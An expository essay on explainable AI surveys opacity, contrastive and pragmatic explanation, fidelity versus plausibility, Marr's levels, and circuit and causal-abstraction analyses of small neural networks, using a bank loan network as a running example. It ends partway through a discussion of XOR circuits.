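# Explaining AI systems in human terms: levels of description, human concepts, and the trade between fidelity and intelligibility

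## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and where does the gap come from?

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to explain why an AI system produced a given output, or how the system works in general. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace the interest back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which followed rules written by human specialists. A person could at least read those rules. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure finds the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with access can read these numbers too, but can learn very little from them about why the system did what it did. Explanation methods are meant to close that gap. Researchers have not even agreed on a name for this aim. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, among them transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility,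 that researchers often use interchangeably.

### What a neural network computes

Take a bank that uses a neural network to estimate how risky a loan would be. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, discusses a machine-learning system for this task, whose input variables include the applicant's income, age and home address. The network receives them as numbers and passes them through layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces a negative total with zero:

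activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The result is the unit's activation for that applicant. Units in the next layer take these activations as inputs, and the last layer produces the output, in this case a risk score. If the score is above some threshold, the bank refuses the loan.

Suppose one unit receives an income of 30 and debts of 20, both in thousands, with weights of 0.5 and −0.8 and a constant of 2. The total is 15 − 16 + 2 = 1, so the activation is 1. With an income of 27, the total would be −0.5 and the activation would be 0, and any further fall in income would leave it at 0. The effect of an extra thousand of income therefore depends on the debts. In the next layer, it also depends on the activations of all the other units.

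The developers choose the layout of the network, the learning procedure and the data, but not the weights. The procedure sets those by repeatedly comparing the network's scores for past loans with what the borrowers did, and shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. As Zednik points out, this is why machine learning can find solutions that no programmer would have thought of, and why the programmers do not know what solution it has found.

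A small network with 20 input variables, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 12,100 weights, not counting the constants. Large language models have billions. A person with the full set of weights can compute the network's output for any applicant, but that isn't enough to understand the network. Zednik gives two reasons. First, the weights interact nonlinearly, as in the example above, so it is very hard to predict what changing one of them will do. Second, networks often learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and these don't map neatly onto single weights, so inspecting the weights one at a time is the wrong way to find them.

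*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule in the glass would produce a mountain of tape. The record would be complete, but it wouldn't be in the terms people use to ask about water, and nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence in it.

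### Kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque when they cannot find out why it does what it does. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning distinguishes deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the way these systems compute and the way people reason. A bank may keep its model secret to protect its business, but a court or an auditor can gain access to it. Most of the bank's applicants cannot read code, but an expert can help them. The mismatch is harder to address, because a network combines a great many quantities at once, while people reason with a few at a time and want each to mean something. Even the bank's own engineers face this problem, despite having full access and the relevant training.

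Much of the later literature starts from a definition by Humphreys, a philosopher of science writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He held that no human can examine and justify every step of a modern computation. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates the idea with an emphasis on time, saying that whoever is responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output soon enough.

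Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, challenges Humphreys on which elements of a process are relevant. A person can know all the elements if the process is treated as, say, one computation from application to score, but not if it is divided into single additions. It is doubtful, however, that each addition matters. To fix the definition, Durán and Formanek had proposed calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. They modelled this on the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a machine had to go through more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart agrees that simulations are opaque in this sense but argues that there is more to opacity.

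The small loan network supports his point. At ten seconds per multiplication, a clerk could work through all 12,100 in about 34 hours and confirm the risk score, but still not know why the network produced it. Beisbart's own proposal fits such cases better. Under it, a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Both definitions measure opacity against what people can do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to this and argues that some opacity does not come from the observer's limits. Zednik instead makes the individual central. For him, a relevant element is one that a particular person can cite to explain the output, and for many people a weight is not that kind of element.

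*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and sometimes to themselves. A loan officer who turns someone down cannot list the events in her brain that led to the decision. People still routinely explain themselves to each other, and psychologists and philosophers have studied how they do it.

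### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and philosophy. He criticized most explainable AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and argued that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Miller also imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it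 labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, but explaining why it chose beetle rather than fly requires the number of eyes, the only difference between the two in his simplified table. A contrastive answer can therefore be short and still complete, if the explainer knows which alternative the person has in mind. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has an implied alternative. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people who ask out of curiosity may want the full causal explanation.

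People also explain an event by selecting one or two of its causes, and hardly anyone expects the full set. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. Biases affect which causes people select, for example a bias towards whatever was abnormal.

Miller also found that explanations citing causes satisfy people more than those citing probabilities. A loan applicant who is told that people with similar records often default may still ask why they do. That question is hard to answer with a system that learned from correlations. An explanation of the network can give the causes of the *score*, but these need not be causes of default.

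Lastly, explanation is social. The explainer fits it to what the listener already believes, and the listener can question it. Miller concludes that extracting and displaying a program's chain of causes is not enough to explain it, and is often the easiest part of the job. His evidence comes mostly from people explaining everyday events to each other. He expects the findings to apply to AI because people tend to treat artificial agents as somewhat human, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

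Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define an explanation as an act of communication that is good to the extent that it enables an audience to draw the inferences it needs for some purpose. A man may say that he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he may say that he doesn't understand it, meaning that he can't repair it. Both statements are true because they relate to different purposes. So we can't say whether a system is explainable without specifying the audience and the purpose.

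Their main case is a model that a military hospital in Beijing used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. It was right for 88% of patients in outside tests, and its developers claimed that it had "good interpretability" for physicians and scientists. Nyrup and Robinson would ask which inferences each group has to draw, since a doctor advising a family about life support has different needs from a scientist studying predictors of recovery. Nyrup and Robinson also report on a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians who used it did not care what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same. They wanted to know what data went into the model, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was for.

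Nyrup and Robinson's standard changes with the purpose, but the purpose comes from the conversation in which someone claims that a system is explainable. Whether the friend understands the fridge depends on whether she could repair it, not on whether she wants to. The standard therefore avoids a kind of arbitrariness that Beisbart worries about in the case of opacity. If relevance depended on a person's own interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it.

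### One refusal, four questions

Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a high risk score and the bank refuses her loan. At least four people may ask why, each with a different contrast in mind.

- The applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than accepting her. She wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds to complain.
- The loan officer has just approved somebody with the same income, and asks why this case came out differently. He has to decide whether to rely on the score.
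- The engineer asks why the current version of the network rates this applicant as risky when last month's version did not. She needs to find something inside the network that she can correct.
- The regulator asks why applicants from one district fare worse than applicants from another. A single refusal is of interest to him mainly as an instance of a pattern.

Zednik draws the same lesson from the loan system, where the elements a bank teller has to know about are of little use to an engineer, who needs the weights or learned representations between input and output. Financial supervisors want explanations for their own reasons. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, treat explainability as essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust, and define it as the extent to which a model's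 output can be explained "to a human". That definition doesn't specify which human, and the four people above need different explanations.

### Fidelity, intelligibility and plausibility

An explanation of the refusal can be good or bad in three separate ways. Fidelity is how closely it matches what the network does or computes; many papers call this faithfulness. Intelligibility is how well a given person can understand and use it. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is true of the network.

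Suppose the applicant's address made the difference. With the same income, age and debts but an address across the river, her score would have been below the threshold. The bank could print out every weight and activation behind the score, which would be perfectly faithful but useless to her. It could tell her that her income was too low for the sum she asked for. She would understand this at once and probably believe it, since banks often say such things, but it would be false of this network. Or the bank could tell her about the address. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, and it is easy to follow, but the loan officer may well not believe it because he thinks the system looks at people's finances. For the regulator, it is the most valuable of the three.

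Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. They add that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reached its prediction would not need one.

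Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a language system supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights accurately describes what the system relied on. This is also a problem for explanatory pragmatism, because its definition, read strictly, would count the highlights as a good explanation for anyone who wants to spot errors. An engineer or regulator who needs to know about the process itself would learn nothing true about it from them, so fidelity has to be a separate requirement for such purposes.

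Miller allows that a convincing explanation may be preferable to a faithful one when the aim is to win people's trust or get them to act beneficially. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that the person asking wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded that it was correct. The loan case supports their view. If an applicant was rejected because of her address but believes the reason was her income, she may save for a year, reapply from the same address, and be rejected again.

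However, a short explanation cannot be expected to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, because it approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They want researchers to establish for which models and tasks, or for which range of inputs, an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts this view of faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Researchers still do not agree on which check to use. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests are indirect and rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

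## At which level of description should behaviour be explained?

The loan officer might say that the network penalises people with heavy debts, while the engineer might say that one of its units has a weight of −0.8 on the second input. Each has chosen a level of description, that is, which details to include and what vocabulary to use. Most people would call the loan officer's description more abstract, but "abstract" has several meanings, and a description can be abstract in one sense but not in another.

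### What "abstract" can mean

Abstraction can mean leaving out detail. If the engineer lists only the 20 largest of the loan network's 12,100 weights, her list is more abstract than the full one, although every item on it is still a weight.

It can also mean describing a whole instead of its parts. "The network gave this applicant a score of 0.794" doesn't mention any units or weights, but it is as exact as a statement about a single unit.

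It can also mean using more general concepts. Calling an applicant overindebted, instead of saying that she earns 27,000 and owes 20,000, groups her with many people whose figures differ from hers. "Overindebted" may also be a good description of what a single unit responds to, so a general concept doesn't have to describe the whole system.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) treats an algorithm as a mathematical object, a program as one way of putting it into code, and a run as one execution of that program on a particular machine with particular data. Creel accordingly distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run,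 including the hardware and the input data.

A person can have one kind of explanation without the others. Zednik mentions a bank teller who has to enter dates of birth with the year first. If she enters the day first, the algorithm and the code may both be correct, and only a record of that run will show why the score was wrong.

A program can lack functional transparency even when people wrote every line of it. Creel's example is climate models, which programmers build over years from many smaller models and hold together with local fixes that have no theoretical basis. Such a model may seem to follow a tidy algorithm that the fixes have altered. Machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that trains the network and the one that the network learns. The loan network's developers chose the training algorithm but don't know which algorithm the network learned.

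Some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have a similar worry. Their computers discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and these physicists object to using neural networks for this because nobody could reconstruct why a network classified a collision as uninteresting. A log of every multiplication would give them run transparency, but they want to know the rule the network follows when it classifies collisions.

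### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed the best-known scheme of levels, which analyses any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementational level covers the physical system that runs the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates the computational level with sorting a list of names. Many procedures can sort the list, and each can run on many kinds of machine.

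Marr also used the example of bird flight, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells. One can explain why birds are able to fly in terms of aerodynamics and lift, or how they fly in terms of feathers, muscles and bones.

Zednik turns Marr's levels into questions and matches them to the people involved with a system. He splits the computational level in two because describing what a network does is different from identifying what its behaviour corresponds to in the world.

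| Question | Marr's level | Who mainly asks it | What would answer it in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | The teller who enters the data | Which score comes out for which inputs |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The applicant, the loan officer, the regulator | Which facts about people and repayment the score follows |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The engineer | Which categories the network has learned and how it combines them |
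| Where does it do it? | Implementational | The engineer, sometimes the regulator | Which hardware processes the data, and in which country |

A story, probably apocryphal, illustrates the difference between what a network does and why it does it. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. Anyone who checked only its answers would have found nothing wrong.

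Two systems can also compute the same thing in different ways. For example, the sum 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) is −1. A system can work out the innermost bracket first, so that after reading the 3 it holds 2 − 3 = −1. Or it can remove the brackets as it goes, flipping signs where necessary, so that at the same point it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained another network to read such intermediate totals from the activations of networks that do these sums. Zednik reports that the totals fitted the second method better.

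His scheme doesn't determine which explanation each person needs. The applicant, the loan officer and the regulator all ask why, at the same level, but each compares the decision with a different alternative and so needs a different answer. The boundaries of Marr's levels are also unclear. *From cacophony to hierarchy* objects that the implementational level lumps together very different things, such as a system's internal causal structure and its interaction with its surroundings. Researchers also disagree about where a network's weights belong. Zednik discusses them as possible, though seldom useful, answers to how-questions, and reserves the implementational level for hardware. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), puts multiplication by the weights at the implementational level.

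The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different set of three, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A person can take this stance by expecting a chess computer to protect its queen, without needing to know anything about the program.

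The design stance is risky with trained networks, which may do something their makers did not intend, as the tank network did.

### One task, two circuits, perhaps one algorithm

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when counting in twelves. Researchers train small networks to add this way with another number, n, in place of 12. Mathematicians understand the task completely, so it is a good one for comparing descriptions at different levels.

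At Marr's computational level, every successful network gets the same description: it returns the remainder of a + b after division by n. That is also true of a printed table of answers. The disagreements began when researchers looked inside, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described networks that place each number at a point on a circle and add the angles of the two inputs. This circuit is now known as the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found that under other training settings a network averages the two points instead, and they named this circuit the Pizza. A single network could even contain both. In formulas, the circuits compute:

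Clock: [cos(2π(a + b)/n), sin(2π(a + b)/n)]

Pizza: ½ [cos(2πa/n) + cos(2πb/n), sin(2πa/n) + sin(2πb/n)]

When n = 12, the inputs 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90° from zero. The Clock gives 120°, the position of 4. The Pizza gives the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies in the direction of 60°. The later units can compute 4 from this because all the pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. The Clock also works for pairs that lie exactly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, but the Pizza can't add these using only one circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which is on the line for every possible answer, so the network needs another circle with the numbers in a different order.

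McCracken and colleagues argue that both circuits are versions of a more abstract algorithm they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, which is 7 × 13, only 10 satisfies both.

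A prime number such as 59 cannot be split up like this. On their account, networks get round the problem by using groups of numbers that are similar instead of groups with the same remainder. A unit learns a wave that goes up and down several times as the number rises from 0 to 58. If it completes five cycles, then numbers 12 apart fall at nearly the same point of the wave, because 5 × 12 = 60, one more than 59. A unit whose wave peaks at 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 12 and 47, and only a little less to 24 and 35. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. (A coset, here, is a group of numbers that share a remainder.)

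A single wave can barely tell the right answer from one that is 12 too high, but several waves together can. McCracken and colleagues model the network's score for a candidate answer k as

score(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + …

where each f is the number of cycles in one wave. The right answer scores 1 on every wave. With n = 59, an answer that is 12 too high scores 0.99 on a wave with five cycles but −0.89 on one with seven, so its total is about 0.1 against 2 for the right answer. They prove that the number of waves needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that the units do learn waves.

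They then checked this on networks of several designs, with one to four layers. The number of waves in the trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. In plain networks, they could replace the units in every layer with fitted waves, and the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the design behind large language models, the layers after the first needed a more complicated wave. When n was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to learn waves that gave exact cosets.

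Their account is abstract in all three ways. It leaves out how the weights produce the waves. It describes the whole network, whereas earlier researchers had used "algorithm" for what a small circuit does with one wave. And it replaces cosets with a more general concept. It predicts roughly how many waves a network will contain, even if nobody has examined that network. But someone with only this account could not tell whether a network would have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because that depends on whether it uses a Clock or a Pizza.

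This description is abstract, but it is specific enough to rule some systems out. A table of answers does not fit it. The simplest one-layer networks, which have no learned encoding of their inputs, do not fit the predicted count, because they learn about n/2 waves, or 29 when n is 59. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a learned encoding reduces the number to a handful, and they suggest that they may have overlooked something important about what the networks learn. They also place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level, although it specifies a procedure and so seems to belong at the algorithmic level. A procedure can evidently be described more or less abstractly, and Marr's single algorithmic level includes all of these descriptions.

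### Explaining by mechanism

Some researchers think a proper explanation has to describe what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, set four conditions for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs.

- An explanation must be model-level, which means that it is about the network itself and not about the larger product built around it, with its search tools and instructions.
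- It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that rely on idealisations, or deliberate falsehoods, to make a system easier to grasp.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output without gaps.
- It must be falsifiable, so that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

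They also distinguish two kinds of fidelity. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. By the second standard, the Clock is a poor explanation of a Pizza network, even if both always give the right sum.

The best argument for this demand is that a network's procedure can't be identified from its outputs alone, and the procedure determines how it handles untested inputs. Engineers who knew that the tank network relied on the weather could have predicted its failure on the first cloudy day. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people who see only a network's outputs have to trust it on its track record, as they would an oracle, whereas seeing its internal steps gives them reasons to believe or doubt a particular answer.

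They admit that an account of the network may not explain a product in which the network calls other programs or works with other networks. They also admit that a correct low-level account may be hard to turn into a higher-level one, just as physicists do not know in general whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from those of particle physics. They accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its use, since someone who has to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it.

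Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend the study of behaviour in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They compare language models to an alien species, and argue that a game of cards with the aliens could teach people things that would be hard to learn from dissection. Researchers experimenting with prompts, the text people give a model, found that many models do better at mathematics when told to think step by step. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that a model could decode a simple cipher but had difficulty encoding text with it. According to Holtzman and Tan, research on internal mechanisms has so far mostly confirmed ideas that people already had, but they consider the two approaches complementary. Experiments with prompts can show that a model encodes text badly, but that result still needs an explanation.

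### Explaining by beliefs and goals

People usually explain each other's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will need to explain AI systems in the same way, and that finding the concepts inside a network is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", which are different propositions (contents that can be true or false). The system's attitude to a proposition also matters, for instance whether it believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. In Chalmers's example, a system that believes that members of some group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

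The bank's regulator would want to know which of these she was dealing with, and she could not learn this from a list of active concepts. Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which researchers would build systems that record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time, using evidence from inside the network as well as from its behaviour. His position is thus compatible with much of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, but he wants the results described in terms of such attitudes.

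Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, and therefore doubt that they can believe or want anything. Chalmers answers that researchers can use broader notions that do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. He also expects more precise terms to replace "belief" and "desire", since these are crude even when applied to people.

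List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives another argument for this level. He points out that when we explain a system's behaviour by its goals, we assume that it had several options and chose one over the others. Such an explanation therefore has the contrastive form that, according to Miller, people look for. If someone asks why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping, "it took the road to be clear" answers the question, whereas a list of activations leaves her to work out the contrast herself.

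Zednik would choose the level according to the question. He holds that physical, mathematical and rational explanations are equally legitimate but differ in how useful they are to a given person. This fits the modular addition case, where the abstract algorithm better explains what the networks have in common, and the circuit better explains which sums will be hard for a particular network. But there may be no true answer at the chosen level. For example, the regulator can ask what the loan network is aiming at, but it may not be aiming at anything.

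### Are high-level descriptions convenient fictions?

A critic may object that the network only multiplies and adds, and that talk of its beliefs is shorthand for people who can't follow the arithmetic. The same objection would apply to the word "overindebted", or to an abstract algorithm.

List replies that a correct low-level description does not make a high-level one false. It can be true both that chemical processes take place in a voter's brain and that she votes for a party because she prefers it. Dennett went further and counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He takes the success of intentional explanations as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence for gravity.

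Usefulness by itself is weak evidence, however. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined helped people to spot errors but described nothing in the system. List has a stronger argument about causes. On his account, a mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. For example, List's intention to vote yes in a committee makes the difference to whether he raises his arm. The exact state of his brain is too specific to make the difference, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently.

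The same test applies to descriptions of the unit in the loan network from the earlier example. For an applicant with debts of 20, the unit's activation is 0 at any income up to 28. Suppose that she earns 27. Her earning no more than 28 makes the difference, because the unit would become active at any higher income. "She earns exactly 27" is too specific, since the activation would also be 0 at 26, and "she earns less than 100" is too general, since many incomes below 100 would activate the unit. The best description of a cause can therefore leave out some detail, but a description that is too abstract does not state the cause.

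None of this shows that a network has beliefs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, give three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network get the thing wrong. Suppose the engineer finds a pattern that appears when applicants are overindebted. She can remove it and see whether the scores change, then insert it while the network processes an applicant with no debts. If the score does not move, "the network takes the applicant to be overindebted" was a fiction. If the score rises as it would for someone with heavy debts, the description has correctly predicted the result of an experiment inside the network, and a critic who calls it a fiction has to explain why. Researchers have developed formal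 versions of this test.

Goals are harder to establish than beliefs. The pattern might represent overindebtedness without the network having any goal, and a network that only returns a score has few ways to pursue one. The case for goals is stronger when a system finds new routes to the same result after someone blocks the old one. Language models may also contradict themselves when people reword a question, which counts against their having stable beliefs. List accepts that this is a serious objection, but agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that the models represent such facts, but it does not show how they use them or whether they have goals.

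## When is a simple description true of the network underneath?

The engineer tests a claim about one pattern when she inserts the "overindebted" pattern into the loan network and watches the score. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to a whole algorithm. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables predict what the network will do after matching changes to its activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea, which comes from the theory of causal models, into a procedure for testing neural networks.

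### Swapping activations between two runs

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first and then c (hypothesis A), or b and c first and then a (hypothesis B). Both hypotheses give the same output for every input, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3), so comparing inputs with outputs can't show which is correct.

To separate them, a researcher writes each hypothesis as an algorithm with an intermediate variable, which is a + b in A and b + c in B. She then chooses the part of the network, perhaps a group of units, that might hold this variable. This pairing of variables with parts of the network is the mapping. She tests it with an interchange intervention:

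1. She runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 9), and records the activations at the chosen place.
2. She runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the activations at that place with the recorded ones and lets the network finish.
3. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

Under A, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 12. Under B, it replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 9 and leaves a at 1, so the output should be 15. An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference, and 18 would mean the chosen place held all the information that determines the output.

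One swap is not enough to show what the chosen place holds, because the network would also output 12 if that place held only c (1 + 2 + 9 = 12). Some source inputs also separate the possibilities better than others. With (4, 5, 6), the source Geiger and colleagues use, A and B both predict 12. With (2, 4, 7), every combination of the three numbers gives a different output, for example 9 for a + b, 12 for b + c and 10 for c alone. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs.

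The general condition is an equation:

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change in the network into a change in the algorithm. Making a change in the network and translating the resulting state with τ should give the same values as translating the change with ω and making it in the algorithm. If this holds for every change the mapping covers, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

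An interchange intervention is a stricter test than probing, in which researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity from a network's activations. Hupkes and colleagues used a probe to read intermediate totals. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention would reveal this, because swapping the information would leave the output unchanged.

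### Partial matches

Few trained networks pass every swap, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree ÷ swaps tried

If the source input is always the same as the base input, accuracy on these swaps equals ordinary task accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. With different sources, the two can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly in all four cases. The algorithm under test has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for 32 swaps in total. The network and the algorithm disagreed on six of them, giving a swap accuracy of 81.25%.

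*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score like 81% as a degree of fidelity, which may be high enough for the algorithm to be a genuine explanation of the network. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger are less sure, and ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps might still be completely misleading.

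They tried the three-number task on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In the first four layers, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, hypothesis A fitted better than B or the third option, adding a and c first, but none fitted fully. A probably fitted best because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

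One hypothesis, that the chosen place holds a + b + c, passed perfectly at every layer. But it has no intermediate step, so it doesn't explain how the network adds. Because a hypothesis can score highly without explaining the computation, Pîslar and colleagues also measure each hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies an intermediate step.

They then assigned different algorithms to different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm covered more than about half the inputs without a failed swap, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. This fits the finding that the network does not switch from one stage of the sum to the next all at once. However, they assigned the inputs by checking where each algorithm scored well, which does not explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

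### Variables spread over many units

A network may store a variable across several units. Let s = a + b, and suppose one unit's activation is 2s + c and another's is s − 2c. Copying either unit from the source run carries over some of both s and c. But twice the first activation plus the second is 5s, and the first minus twice the second is 5c, so the researcher can replace the first combination with its value from the source run and keep the second. With (1, 2, 3) as the original input and (4, 5, 9) as the source, as before, the two activations change from 9 and −3 to 21 and 3. These correspond to s = 9 and c = 3, and the network outputs 12.

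Working with combinations of neurons amounts to rotating the axes along which we measure activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds a suitable rotation through small adjustments, much as training finds a network's weights.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case where researchers had to rotate a network's activations. The network had learned a task that psychologists give to people and animals, which presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers found no group of units that behaved like "the first pair is the same", but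 after the rotation they found both of the algorithm's intermediate variables.

### Many explanations of one small network

A successful test shows that an algorithm fits the network, but other algorithms may fit it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

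They searched it in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections, by deleting everything else and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning each unit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The average circuit had 536 such interpretations.

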